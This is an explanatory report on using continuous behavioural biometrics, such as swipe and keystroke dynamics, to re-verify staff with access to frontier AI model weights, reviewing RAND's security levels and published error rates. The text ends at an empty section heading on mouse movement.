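# Continuous behavioural biometrics for re-verifying staff with access to frontier model weights

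## What re-verification is meant to catch

Behavioural biometrics are measurements of how a person acts, such as typing rhythm or the path of a mouse pointer, that a computer can use to recognise that person. Most login systems check identity once, at the start of a session. Continuous authentication repeats the check in the background until the session ends, using measurements from the user's ordinary work. *Examining the Current Status and Emerging Trends in Continuous Authentication Technologies* (Jeong and Zolotavkin, 2022) reviewed more than 2,300 articles and found three main lines of research: keystroke dynamics (the timing of key presses and releases), mouse dynamics (pointer movements and clicks) and touch dynamics (swipes, scrolls and other touchscreen gestures).

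Re-verification means checking, during a session, that the user is still the authorised person. Companies that build frontier AI models, which match or exceed the best of their time, could use it to protect the files that make up a model. Some staff can access these files, and a thief who takes over one of their logged-in sessions is already past many of the company's defences.

### Model weights and the people who can reach them

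A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND that draws on interviews with 32 experts, puts the weight files of frontier models in the terabytes. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training, but needs suitable hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, to run the copy. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

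The company cannot recall a stolen copy of the weights or disable it on someone else's machine. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that whoever holds the weights can also strip out the safety training. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

Misuse of a model that stays on the company's own servers is easier to contain than theft of its weights, because cutting off access doesn't recover stolen weights. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling firms who had exploited a flaw to get an access key and were using its models, including the highly capable Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this route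 had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

Weights also differ from algorithmic insights, the methods and design knowledge behind a model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observed in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that these insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpsed screen, but a company can isolate weights as a single digital object. Stealing weights over the network means moving a huge file through an account or a piece of software, so checking who is using the account might help.

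Weight access means the permissions that let a person read, move or change model weights, or change the systems that guard them. The people who need it include model developers, the engineers who build the computing infrastructure, and interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a model. RAND noted that popular interpretability tools provide full access to the weights. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an August 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview with the RAND report's lead author, gives an estimate of hundreds of such people, even at the labs that took security most seriously.

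Nevo thought that was far too many, and used a calculation to show why. If a chief executive is 98 per cent confident that each of 50 employees would not steal the weights, the chance that none of them does is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 per cent, which leaves nearly a two-thirds chance of a leak. The calculation assumes the employees act independently, and the 98 per cent is an illustration rather than a measurement. Still, the risk depends heavily on headcount. At the same level of trust, a leak has about a one-in-three chance with 20 people and is almost certain with 200.

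RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level would probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, SL2 professionals making opportunistic attempts, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, and SL4 the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups. SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority, and RAND judged it unattainable in 2024.

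RAND's scheme covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The SL3 benchmark limits how many people have access, with lower limits for more powerful kinds of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much output they can extract, up to 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 may be able to make copies. RAND's experts disagreed about such figures. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to roughly the low tens, while others thought so large a reduction unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

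The same level calls for an insider-threat programme, with background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems, and training in what to report. On the value of reporting, RAND cited a US Department of Defense finding that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data out of their organisations.

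Labs' security practices are only partly public. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops. The companies' own statements mostly describe controls and give few numbers. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, from 2024, describes a system in which access to weight storage requires approval from several people and expires unless renewed. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, from May 2025, describes more than 100 security controls, including two-party authorisation for weight access and limits on how fast data can leave the secure environment. Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

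OpenAI tightened security in its research environment again in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from August, reports a reduction in standing privileges, which are permissions that stay switched on even when no one needs them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), from September, also reports encryption of checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights. Both changes responded mainly to what AI models with strong hacking skills might do, and only incidentally to the risk from staff. In a 2025 statement for OpenAI for Countries, its programme of partnerships with governments, OpenAI had promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of all personnel with access to its systems and models. A company could keep such a promise by reviewing access logs, without measuring how anyone types. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor OpenAI's two 2026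 posts give the number of people with access to weights.

### Logging in and staying logged in

A login establishes who is present at one moment. Afterwards the computer usually relies on a session token, a string of characters that the user's software sends with every request, and anyone who can send a valid token gets the authorised person's permissions. Jeong and Zolotavkin noted that a system that checks identity only at login cannot detect whether the same person still controls the session. Their examples are a password shared with a colleague and a laptop left unlocked.

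Conventional controls narrow this gap but don't close it. Under RAND's SL1, screens lock after a short idle period, such as 60 seconds. Under SL2, users touch a hardware key again when they attempt a sensitive action more than about a minute after the last check. But the screen locks only when the computer is idle, so an intruder who sits down and starts typing within the minute keeps it unlocked.

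What the intruder can do depends on the session's permissions. In one of RAND's examples, the interface to the weights releases no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to extract. RAND advises assuming that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, because a compressed or partial copy may work nearly as well. Extracting a tenth of the terabyte would still take about 28 years. It is much more urgent to catch an intruder using the session of someone who can make whole copies or edit the code that enforces the limit.

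There are four ways in which access by a member of staff can go wrong during a session:

- An authorised person walks away from an unlocked machine and someone else starts using it.
- An attacker steals the session token or takes remote control of the machine, and works under the authorised person's name from somewhere else.
- An authorised person knowingly lets someone else do the work.
- An authorised insider, the person who really did log in, misuses access that is legitimately theirs.

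The unattended machine, the stolen session and the stand-in all raise a question of identity. They are forms of session takeover, in which someone or something else uses an authorised person's logged-in session. The stand-in is an awkward case because the authorised person is helping and can log in again whenever the system asks, but the person using the session is still someone else.

Even a flawless biometric system would correctly accept an authorised insider all day. That is a severe limit, because many of the human routes to the weights that worried RAND's experts end with the right person at the keyboard. An adversary can bribe or extort an employee, or train a promising candidate and wait for the company to hire them. Nevo told 80,000 Hours that recruiters use a crude bribe less often than a story that fits what the employee already believes, for example that the public deserves to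 know more about what the models can do.

RAND observed that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who masquerade as insiders. Re-verification can expose these outsiders, but it does not reduce the risk from insiders themselves, so it is unsuitable as an insider-threat control.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Biometric systems perform either verification or identification. Verification compares new input with one person's record to test a claimed identity, which in a logged-in session is the name on the account. Identification compares the input with many people's records to find out whose it is. Identification is harder because each extra record is another chance of a wrong match. If each comparison has a 1 per cent chance of matching the wrong person, and the comparisons are independent, a search through 100 people's records produces at least one wrong match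 about 63 per cent of the time. Re-verification is a form of verification, so it can indicate that the user is probably not the account holder, but not who the user is.

The system first records a person's behaviour during an enrolment period. From the recordings it builds a template, a stored model of how that person types or moves the pointer. It then scores new input by how closely it fits the template, and accepts the user if the score is above a threshold. On the scale used below, a higher score means a closer fit, but some systems report a distance instead, where lower is better.

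People do not type identically from one hour to the next, and two people can type alike, so some decisions will be wrong. The false-accept rate (FAR) is the share of decisions about an impostor in which the system accepts them. The false-reject rate (FRR) is the share of decisions about the authorised person in which the system rejects them. To see how the two rates are related, suppose a system scores ten typing samples from the authorised person and ten from an impostor, each from 0 to 100.

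| Who was typing | Ten scores, from highest to lowest |
|---|---|
| Authorised person | 94, 91, 88, 85, 83, 81, 74, 69, 63, 52 |
| Impostor | 77, 66, 61, 55, 48, 43, 37, 31, 24, 15 |

With the threshold at 50, all of the authorised person's scores pass, so the FRR is zero. But four of the impostor's scores (77, 66, 61 and 55) also pass, so the FAR is 40 per cent. Raising the threshold to 70 cuts the FAR to 10 per cent, because only the 77 still passes, but it also rejects the authorised person's 69, 63 and 52, which raises the FRR to 30 per cent. At 80, the FAR is zero and the FRR is 40 per cent.

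No threshold eliminates both errors, because the two rows overlap, with the impostor's best score above the authorised person's four worst. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires separating the two people's scores better, by using more informative measurements or more of them in each decision.

At a threshold of 65, the system accepts two impostor scores and rejects two authorised ones, so FAR and FRR are both 20 per cent. This shared value is the equal error rate (EER). Researchers like it because it summarises a system in a single number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. Few organisations would want to operate at the threshold where the two rates are equal, though. A lab guarding weights might tolerate many false rejections to keep impostors out, or it might find that constantly interrupted engineers look for ways around the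 system.

Two systems with the same EER can also differ in what matters most, which is how often they reject the authorised person when the threshold is high enough to shut the impostor out completely. If the impostor's best score were 89 instead of 77, the EER would still be 20 per cent, because the same two impostor scores would pass at a threshold of 65. But shutting the impostor out completely would take a threshold of about 90, and the authorised person would then fail eight times in ten instead of four.

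Ten scores is also a very small sample. If none of ten impostor attempts succeeds, the measured FAR is zero, but a true rate of 26 per cent would still produce that result one time in twenty if the attempts are independent.

### Evidence on lab staff

Nobody has published a trial of behavioural biometrics on staff with access to frontier model weights, so there are no published figures for error rates at their own workstations or for how often a system would interrupt them. The technique is not among the measures that RAND lists for SL1 to SL3. The closest is automated anomaly detection at SL3, which looks for signs such as unusual data volumes and long connections, regardless of who is typing.

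There is little experience of real use in other settings either. Jeong and Zolotavkin found that practical applications of continuous authentication had been limited and had run into problems with privacy, security and usability, and that researchers had not agreed on how to evaluate the systems. They cited an earlier survey of continuous authentication with internet-connected devices, in which 54 of 199 studies were not linked to any actual application. The case for or against using behavioural biometrics at a lab therefore has to rely on studies of people other than lab staff doing other tasks, and much of that work was done on phones.

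## How swipes become an identity score

A touch-dynamics system reduces each swipe to a list of measurements, scores them against the authorised person's template, and combines the scores from several swipes into one decision. Systems that use typing or mouse movement follow the same steps with different measurements, so the phone studies also help explain how the method works on desktop computers.

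*Touchalytics* (Frank, Biedert and colleagues, 2012) described an early system that researchers still use for comparison. Its error rates are outdated, because later tests on the same recordings gave much worse results. But the design is simple enough to follow from a single swipe to a decision.

### Recording a swipe

Frank and colleagues recruited 41 people, most of them in their twenties, and told them that the study was about how people read and view images on smartphones. The researchers hid the real purpose because people may swipe differently if they know someone is analysing their swipes. Each participant read three Wikipedia extracts on an Android phone, which took mostly vertical strokes, and then looked for differences between pairs of similar pictures, which took horizontal ones. The app placed the pictures in each pair far enough apart that moving between them took at least two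 swipes.

After each text, participants put the phone down to answer questions on paper. They might hold it differently when they picked it up again, so the researchers counted each text as a separate session. A week later, participants who had agreed to a follow-up read one more text and compared one more pair of pictures.

The phone records a swipe as a series of readings, each giving the time, the finger's position and pressure, the area of screen it covers, and the orientation of the finger and the phone. The median gap between readings was 17 milliseconds, so a swipe that lasts a third of a second produces about 20 of them. A stroke is all the readings from when the finger touches the screen until it lifts. The system ignored very short strokes, which were probably taps, because a tap has no meaningful direction or shape.

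### From readings to features

Two swipes by the same person rarely contain the same number of readings, so they are awkward to compare directly. Frank and colleagues instead proposed 30 features, which are numbers that describe a stroke as a whole.

Suppose a thumb swipes up a screen in a quarter of a second. It starts 300 pixels from the left edge and 900 from the top, and lifts 340 from the left and 500 from the top. The straight-line distance is √(40² + 400²), or about 402 pixels. If the thumb actually travelled 420 pixels along a slight arc, its average speed was 1,680 pixels a second, and the ratio of the straight-line distance to the path length is 0.96, compared with 1 for a perfectly straight swipe.

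The largest gap between the path and the straight line also measures curvature. The system recorded which side of the line the path bulged towards, since that might depend on whether the person is left-handed. The acceleration over the first few readings measures how abruptly the finger starts moving, and the speed over the last few separates people who stop before lifting their finger from those who flick the page and let it keep scrolling. The system also recorded pressure and contact area in the middle of the stroke.

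To find out which features differed most between people, the researchers calculated what fraction of the uncertainty about who had made a stroke each feature removed. The fraction is 1 − H(U|F)/H(U), where H(U) is the uncertainty about the user before measuring the feature and H(U|F) is the uncertainty afterwards. A feature that identified the user with certainty would have a value of 100 per cent.

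Contact area was the most informative feature, at about 21 per cent, followed by speed in the slower parts of the stroke (20 per cent) and pressure (17 per cent). No other feature exceeded about 11 per cent. In scrolling, the finger's horizontal position was more informative than its vertical position. A stroke's vertical start and end points depend partly on how fast the person wants to scroll, while its horizontal position depends only on habit.

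These percentages cannot be added up, because many features overlap. For example, a long path nearly always means a long straight-line distance too, so the researchers left path length and two other redundant features out of the classifier.

### From features to a score

A classifier is a program that uses labelled examples to sort new ones into classes. Here one class contains the authorised person's enrolment strokes and the other contains strokes from other participants. Frank and colleagues first put all the features on a common scale, so that large values such as pixel counts did not outweigh small ones. They then tried two classifiers.

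The nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training strokes and finds the ones most similar to each new stroke. The number of neighbours was 1, 3, 5 or 7, whichever worked best on the training data. If five of the seven nearest strokes came from the authorised person, the new stroke scores five out of seven.

The support-vector machine instead calculates a boundary between the two classes, with as wide a margin as possible on either side. The boundary can curve, which helps when one person's strokes are surrounded by other people's. A stroke's score is its distance from the boundary, positive on the authorised person's side and negative on the other. This classifier had the lower error rate in all the main tests.

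The system used separate classifiers for vertical and horizontal strokes, because strokes of the same kind are easier to compare. Accuracy varies with direction. *FETA* (2022) reports mean EERs from 8.4 per cent for leftward swipes to 19.0 per cent for downward scrolls, though its classifiers had far fewer downward scrolls to train on.

Separate classifiers for different stroke directions may still be unnecessary. In *An Omnidirectional Approach to Touch-based Continuous Authentication*, Aaby, Giuffrida and colleagues (2023) trained a single classifier on strokes in all directions from 35 people and tested it on strokes made at least a day later. With five strokes combined, its EER was 17.9 per cent, compared with 18.1 per cent for the best pair of separate classifiers.

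### Why one swipe is not enough

Frank and colleagues measured an EER of about 13 per cent when each decision used a single stroke. Some of the error comes from random variation between strokes, and averaging several scores reduces it.

Suppose each score is the person's typical score plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. If the noise in different strokes is independent, the variances add, so the sum of n scores has a variance of nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², leaving a variance of σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n. Averaging four strokes halves the noise, and averaging 11 cuts it to 30 per cent. The gap between the authorised person's typical score and the impostor's does not change, so their averages overlap less than their individual scores.

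But strokes from the same sitting are not independent. Someone who is lying on a sofa, or holding the phone in the other hand, will swipe a little unusually every time, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the strokes share. If each score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the average of n scores has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With a correlation of 0.25, averaging 11 strokes reduces the standard deviation only to 56 per cent of that for a single stroke, and no number of strokes can reduce it below 50 per cent.

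The measured error rates look much more like the correlated case. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an EER of 13 per cent for one stroke would fall to about 0.01 per cent with 11 independent strokes, but only to 2.3 per cent if the scores for different strokes had a correlation of 0.25. Frank and colleagues found that the EER levelled off at 2 to 3 per cent with 11 or 12 strokes, with no further change up to 20.

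The system therefore combined 11 strokes, since more would have delayed the decision without making it more reliable. The median participant made one stroke every 3.9 seconds while reading and one a second while comparing pictures, so the first decision came after about 43 seconds of reading or 11 seconds of comparing pictures. After that, each new stroke replaced the oldest of the 11, so a new decision followed every stroke.

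### What the 2012 tests found

The median EER across participants was 0 per cent within a session, 2 to 3 per cent between sessions on the same day, and below 4 per cent a week later. Half the participants did no better than these medians, and even within a session, the EER for a few people reached 10 per cent.

The 0 per cent figure comes from an easy test. To imitate a single session, the researchers drew training and test strokes at random from all the sessions, so the classifier had already trained on strokes from the same sessions it was tested on. The test after a week was harder, but scrolling unexpectedly gave a lower median error than it had between sessions on the same day. The researchers suspected this was because the text was shorter, which gave people less time to shift their grip.

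They also checked whether the system was partly recognising the phone or the experimenter rather than the participant. Error rates were on average about two percentage points higher when all participants used the same phone. The groups were too small to establish the cause, and the researchers advised against interpreting differences smaller than 2 per cent. By that standard, the results within a session and between sessions are barely distinguishable.

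Frank and colleagues ruled out using their method as the only long-term check on a user. They thought it could let a phone stay unlocked for a few minutes longer, or serve as one measurement among several. They also declined to extend the result to tablets. A larger screen shows more at once, so people swipe less often and the system gets less data. People also have more freedom in how they move on a larger screen.

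### The Oxford comparison

By the early 2020s, researchers had proposed dozens of touch systems and tested most of them on different data under different rules. Georgiev, Eberz and Martinovic, at Oxford, set out to compare them fairly in *Techniques for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication*. They reviewed 30 studies, collected 149 features from them, and tested 204 configurations of features, classifiers and ways of combining strokes. Their main dataset covers 470 people, of whom 64 had used the same phone model in at least two sessions and provided all the data the test needed. They trained on each person's earlier sessions and tested on later ones, with impostors whose strokes were not in the training data.

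The best configuration averaged the outputs of three classifiers: a support-vector machine, a neural network and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its mean EER was 11.67 per cent with one stroke, 6.35 per cent with five and 4.80 per cent with 16.

The choice of classifier made a large difference. On single strokes, averaged over all the feature sets, the support-vector machine had an EER of 15.9 per cent and nearest neighbours 18.2 per cent. Two classifiers that learned only from the authorised person's strokes did much worse, at about 26 per cent each. The researchers thought tuning might improve them.

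How the system combined the strokes mattered less, except that voting did clearly worse. Averaging five scores gave 6.35 per cent and taking their median gave 6.47 per cent, but letting each stroke cast a yes-or-no vote gave 10.59 per cent. A vote records only whether a stroke passes, so it discards useful information about how closely the stroke fits the template. An earlier version of the study, *Techniques for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication Modeling* (Georgiev, Eberz and Martinovic, 2022), also trained a small neural network to combine the scores, which reached 6.28 per cent, hardly better than a plain average.

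The Oxford researchers ran the *Touchalytics* features on the *Touchalytics* recordings and got an EER several times higher than the one published in 2012. They attributed the difference to fairer test rules, which only 16 of the 41 participants satisfied, and to reporting the mean, which gives more weight to badly recognised people than the median does.

The Oxford results also show that waiting for more strokes helps little. The last column of the table below shows what the EER would be if the strokes were independent, calculated from the same bell curves as before.

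| Study | Strokes combined | EER with one stroke | Measured EER when combined | EER if strokes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and colleagues | 11 | 13% | 2–3% | 0.01% |
| Georgiev and colleagues | 5 | 11.7% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Georgiev and colleagues | 16 | 11.7% | 4.8% | under 0.001% |
| Aaby and colleagues | 5 | 24.7% | 17.9% | 6.3% |
| Aaby and colleagues | 10 | 24.7% | 15.9% | 1.5% |

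The calculation is rough because it treats an average over many people as if it described one typical person. Some of the gap probably comes from people whom the system recognises poorly however many strokes it collects. Either way, a company can improve a touch system's accuracy only so far by collecting more strokes. Aaby and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten strokes.

### Results since 2024

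Most of these experiments gave people set tasks, which makes their strokes more alike than in everyday use. *Active User Authentication for Smartphones* (2016) analysed swipes from people who used a phone with no assigned task. Its best EER was 22.1 per cent, which the paper called unsatisfactory for practical use.

Newer systems cope better when people use their phones freely. *SwipeFormer* (Delgado-Santos, Tolosana and colleagues, 2024) collected swipes from 232 people on Android and 232 on iOS, who used their own phones as they liked in two sessions at least a week apart. Its system uses a transformer, a type of neural network that processes a whole sequence at once, and reached EERs of 6.6 per cent on Android and 3.6 per cent on iOS. These results do not come from swipes alone, because the system also used the phone's motion sensors. On the *Touchalytics* recordings its EER was 11.0 per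 cent, still lower than those of earlier systems under the same test conditions.

Neural networks can also work without hand-made features. *Contrastive Learning for Continuous Touch-Based Authentication* (Qiao, Zhai and Wang, 2025) trained one on raw sequences of readings to judge whether two strokes came from the same person. It was right for 97.7 per cent of pairs from the study's own 29 participants and 99.1 per cent of pairs from the *Touchalytics* data. The paper gives no EER, and accuracy on pairs does not show how the errors divide between false accepts and false rejects.

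*Continuous Authentication Through Touch Stroke Analysis with Explainable AI (xAI)* (2026) uses a larger sample of 48,000 strokes from 150 people, mostly students. Its best classifier was 97 per cent accurate. But each person took part in only one session, so the result doesn't show whether the system would recognise them the next day.

The same paper proposes a running score instead of one based on a fixed set of strokes. Each new stroke contributes 30 per cent of the updated score and the previous score contributes 70 per cent, so older strokes gradually count for less. If the strokes were independent, this would smooth out noise about as well as a plain average of six strokes. The user must log in again when the running score stays below the threshold for three strokes in a row.

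The lowest recent error rate comes from a thumb press rather than a swipe. *BioMoTouch* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported an EER of 0.27 per cent from a single press lasting 0.8 seconds. The system combines motion-sensor readings with the pattern that the thumb makes on the touchscreen's electrical sensors, which partly reflects the shape of the finger. Each source alone gave an EER of about 1 per cent. The researchers used 15 of the 38 participants to train the part of the system that extracts features, which left 23 to enrol and test. When eight people repeated the test over five weeks, the EER ranged from 0.27 to 1.08 per cent.

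In the main test, participants sat still, held the phone in both hands and pressed a marked spot, much as they would to unlock it with a fingerprint. Ordinary scrolling produces far less uniform input. The result is therefore better evidence for a quick, deliberate check than for continuous background authentication.

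## Typing and mouse movement as evidence at a workstation

A physical keyboard gives a re-verification system less to measure than a touchscreen does. For each keystroke, an ordinary keyboard reports the key and the times it was pressed and released. It does not report pressure or contact area, which were among the three most informative features of a swipe in the *Touchalytics* tests. That leaves timing, which is easy to collect because a web page can record key presses and releases without any special permission, as Acien, Morales and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *TypeNet*.

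### Hold times and flight times

The hold time of a key runs from the moment a person presses it to the moment they release it. The flight time runs from the release of one key to the press of the next. Suppose someone types "run" and the computer records these times, in milliseconds:

| Key | Pressed | Released | Hold time | Flight time to next key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | 95 | 95 | 45 |
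| u | 140 | 230 | 90 | −20 |
| n | 210 | 315 | 105 | – |

The flight time from "r" to "u" is 140 − 95 = 45 milliseconds. From "u" to "n" it is 210 − 230 = −20, which is negative because the person pressed "n" before letting go of "u". Fast typists often overlap keys like this, and how much they do so is a useful measurement. Kaluarachchi, Kandanaarachchi and colleagues included the median negative flight time among their 24 features in *Transfer Learning of Keystroke Dynamics for Cross-Device User Authentication* (2026).

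Systems also use the interval between two presses (140 and 70 milliseconds in the example) and the interval between two releases (135 and 85). The terms are not standard. Some researchers call the press-to-press interval the flight time, so two papers can report different flight times for the same typing.

### Fixed text and free text

A password is fixed text. The person types the same characters in the same order every time, so the system can compare each interval with earlier measurements of the same movement. Continuous authentication has to work with free text, meaning whatever the person happens to type, because staff spend a few seconds typing a password and then hours typing other things.

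Free text is harder to compare because a new sample contains different words from the enrolment samples, and some of its key pairs may not appear in them. People also type less steadily when they are working out what to write. Dibya, Minar and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, explained that people type a password from muscle memory as one practised movement, which keeps its timing within a narrow range, while composing text takes thought, which makes the timing vary more.

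Keystroke recognition can be much less accurate on free text than on fixed text. *Keystroke Biometrics in Response to Fake News Propagation in a Global Pandemic* (2020) describes an early study in which correct classifications fell from 90 per cent to 23 per cent when the researchers switched from fixed to free text. Dibya and colleagues took a network that was at least 96 per cent accurate on a password and applied it to free text from another dataset, where it was about 33 per cent accurate.

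Early free-text systems compared a person's timings for short key sequences, such as "t" followed by "h", so they needed enough typing for the common sequences to recur. Acien and colleagues cited research suggesting that these methods needed about 10,000 keystrokes for the template and 1,000 for each decision. Typing 1,000 keystrokes took people six minutes on average.

### How TypeNet compares two samples

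TypeNet, a neural network, needs far less text. It turns each typing sample into a vector, a list of 128 numbers that work like coordinates. Training places vectors from the same person close together and vectors from different people far apart, whatever words they typed.

The system first describes each keystroke with five numbers: the hold time, the flight time, the press-to-press and release-to-release intervals, and a code for the key. A sample of 50 keystrokes becomes a table with 50 rows and five columns. The system cuts off the end of samples that are too long and fills the remaining rows of short ones with zeros, which the network ignores. TypeNet is a recurrent network, so it processes the rows in order and carries information from one keystroke to the next. This lets it respond to rhythms that run across several keys.

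Acien and colleagues trained the desktop version on typing from 68,000 people. Each training example combined three samples: an anchor (A) and a positive (P) from the same person, and a negative (N) from someone else. The penalty for each example was

max(0, d(A,P)² − d(A,N)² + 1.5)

where d is the straight-line distance between two vectors. Suppose the two samples from the same person are 0.8 apart, and the other person's sample is 1.2 from the anchor. The penalty is 0.64 − 1.44 + 1.5 = 0.70, so training adjusts the network to bring the matching samples closer and move the other one away. With the other person's sample at a distance of 1.5, the sum would be −0.11. The penalty would then be zero, and the example would cause no further adjustment.

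The system can enrol a new person without retraining the network. It runs a few of their samples through the network and stores the resulting vectors as the template. To check new typing, it converts the typing into a vector and averages its distances to the stored vectors. If the distances to five stored vectors are 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is 0.7. A lower score means a closer match, so a system with a threshold of 1.0 would accept the user.

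The test data came from volunteers who visited a website run by researchers at Aalto University in Finland. Each volunteer read, memorised and typed 15 English sentences. This falls between fixed and free text, because the words varied but the volunteers did not compose them. TypeNet's mean EER was 2.2 per cent for 1,000 people whose typing was not used in training, with five enrolment sentences and up to 50 keystrokes per decision. The EER was 5.4 per cent with one enrolment sentence and 1.6 per cent with ten. The volunteers averaged about five keys a second, so 50 keystrokes took about ten seconds.

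The training method made a large difference. When Acien and colleagues instead trained the network to identify who produced each sample, the EER was 10.8 per cent, although they also trained that version on data from only 10,000 people.

Allowing 70 keystrokes per decision reduced the EER from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent, and higher limits brought almost no further improvement. Swipe systems also level off, but here the reason is probably just that the sentences were no more than 70 characters long, so a limit of 150 keystrokes mostly padded the samples with zeros. The experiment doesn't show whether more actual typing would help.

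Because the network receives the key codes, it might recognise people by what they write instead of how they type. Acien and colleagues checked whether samples with similar wording also had similar vectors. They found practically no relationship on desktop keyboards but a clear one on phones.

### The Keystroke Verification Challenge

Published results for keystroke systems were as hard to compare as those for touch systems. *KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes a common test, the Keystroke Verification Challenge (KVC), which uses the Aalto recordings of more than 185,000 people typing on desktop or phone keyboards. In the desktop task, teams trained their systems on data from 115,120 people, and the organisers tested the systems on another 15,000. Each test subject had five enrolment sentences, ten genuine test sentences and 20 impostor sentences. Half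 of the impostor sentences came from people of the same gender and age group as the subject.

The best of the eight systems came from a one-person team at the University of Buenos Aires. Its EER was 3.33 per cent on desktop keyboards and 3.61 per cent on phones. When the threshold was set to accept 1 per cent of impostor samples, the system rejected 17.44 per cent of genuine samples on phones and 11.96 per cent on desktops, so the authorised person would fail about one sentence in eight on a desktop. The table gives desktop results for the two leading systems and for TypeNet, which the organisers ran for comparison.

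| System | EER | Genuine samples rejected at 10% FAR | At 1% FAR | At 0.1% FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires | 3.33% | 0.51% | 11.96% | 44.17% |
| VeriKVC | 4.03% | 1.05% | 18.79% | 59.05% |
| TypeNet | 6.76% | 3.45% | 39.57% | 77.40% |

Cutting the winning system's false accepts to a tenth nearly quadrupled its false rejects. VeriKVC ranked second, but at the threshold where it rejected only 0.1 per cent of genuine samples, it accepted more than half of the impostor samples.

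TypeNet's EER in the challenge is three times the figure Acien and colleagues published, mostly because the two groups set the threshold differently. Acien and colleagues calculated each person's EER using a threshold suited to that person, then averaged the results. The KVC ranking applies one threshold to everyone. With individual thresholds, TypeNet's EER in the challenge was 2.71 per cent and the winner's was 0.77 per cent.

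A company could set individual thresholds too, but it should expect a smaller improvement. The organisers chose each person's best threshold from the same 30 test scores they used to measure the error, and 20 of those scores came from impostors. A company enrolling a new engineer has no recordings of the intruder who might later use the engineer's session.

The winning system was about equally accurate for most groups, ranging from 94.4 per cent for women aged 45 to 79 to 96.8 per cent for men aged 18 to 26. But the volunteers had chosen to take an online typing test, and most reported that they were from the United States and were native English speakers. Each also typed all 15 sentences in one sitting on one device. The challenge is therefore good evidence that ten seconds of typing can distinguish a great many people on the same day, but it provides no evidence about whether typing can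 still identify them on a later day.

### Everyday typing

TypeNet did much worse on recordings of ordinary computer use. The Clarkson II dataset covers 103 people typing freely and unsupervised over two and a half years. Acien and colleagues tested TypeNet on 91 of them without retraining it. Its equal error rate was 26.8 per cent with five enrolment samples and 50 keystrokes per decision, and 17.2 per cent with ten samples and 150 keystrokes.

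Some of this error comes from using a network trained on short copied sentences. Acien and colleagues cited two systems developed on the Clarkson II data itself. One had an error rate of 10.4 per cent using 1,000 keystrokes per decision, and the other had a rate of 7.8 per cent using 200 key pairs. Even these rates are more than three times TypeNet's on the Aalto sentences, and both systems needed several times as much typing.

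Free text can give a lower error rate than copied text, though. The Buffalo dataset contains three typing sessions per person over 28 days, in which people copied a set text and answered questions in their own words. TypeNet's EER was 9.5 per cent for the copied text and 7.6 per cent for the answers. The length of the recording period and the lack of supervision may explain more of the Clarkson II result than the freedom to choose words.

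In October 2026, Dibya and colleagues used both kinds of text in one design. Their system checks how the user types a password at login and then monitors how they type free text during the session. If the free-text typing looks wrong, the user has to type the password again.

For the login check, the researchers used recordings of 133 people who typed the phrase "greyc laboratory" repeatedly over 110 days. They trained on the first quarter of each person's sessions, used the next 15 per cent for tuning and tested on the rest. The equal error rate was 3.77 per cent. With the threshold set for a false acceptance rate of about 5 per cent, the system accepted 96.87 per cent of genuine samples according to one part of the paper and 88.26 per cent according to another.

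A more serious weakness of the login result is that the system's most important feature was the day of the week, with the hour of the day ranked sixth. People may have tended to take part on particular days, in which case the system was partly recognising their timetables. Recognising timetables would not help against an intruder who sits down at a colleague's desk during a normal working day.

The free-text monitor is closer to what continuous authentication requires. It combines the scores of four neural networks and was tested on 75 people from the Buffalo dataset. Its EER was 10.05 per cent. At a FAR of 5 per cent, it accepted 83.53 per cent of genuine samples and rejected about one in six. Each sample was a single word, and a practical system would combine many words before interrupting anyone.

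Dibya and colleagues multiplied the two EERs to estimate that an impostor would get past both checks 0.38 per cent of the time. This assumes that the checks fail independently and that the impostor has to pass both. An intruder who takes over an open session skips the login, so only the free-text error rate applies until the monitor raises an alarm.

### Mouse movement

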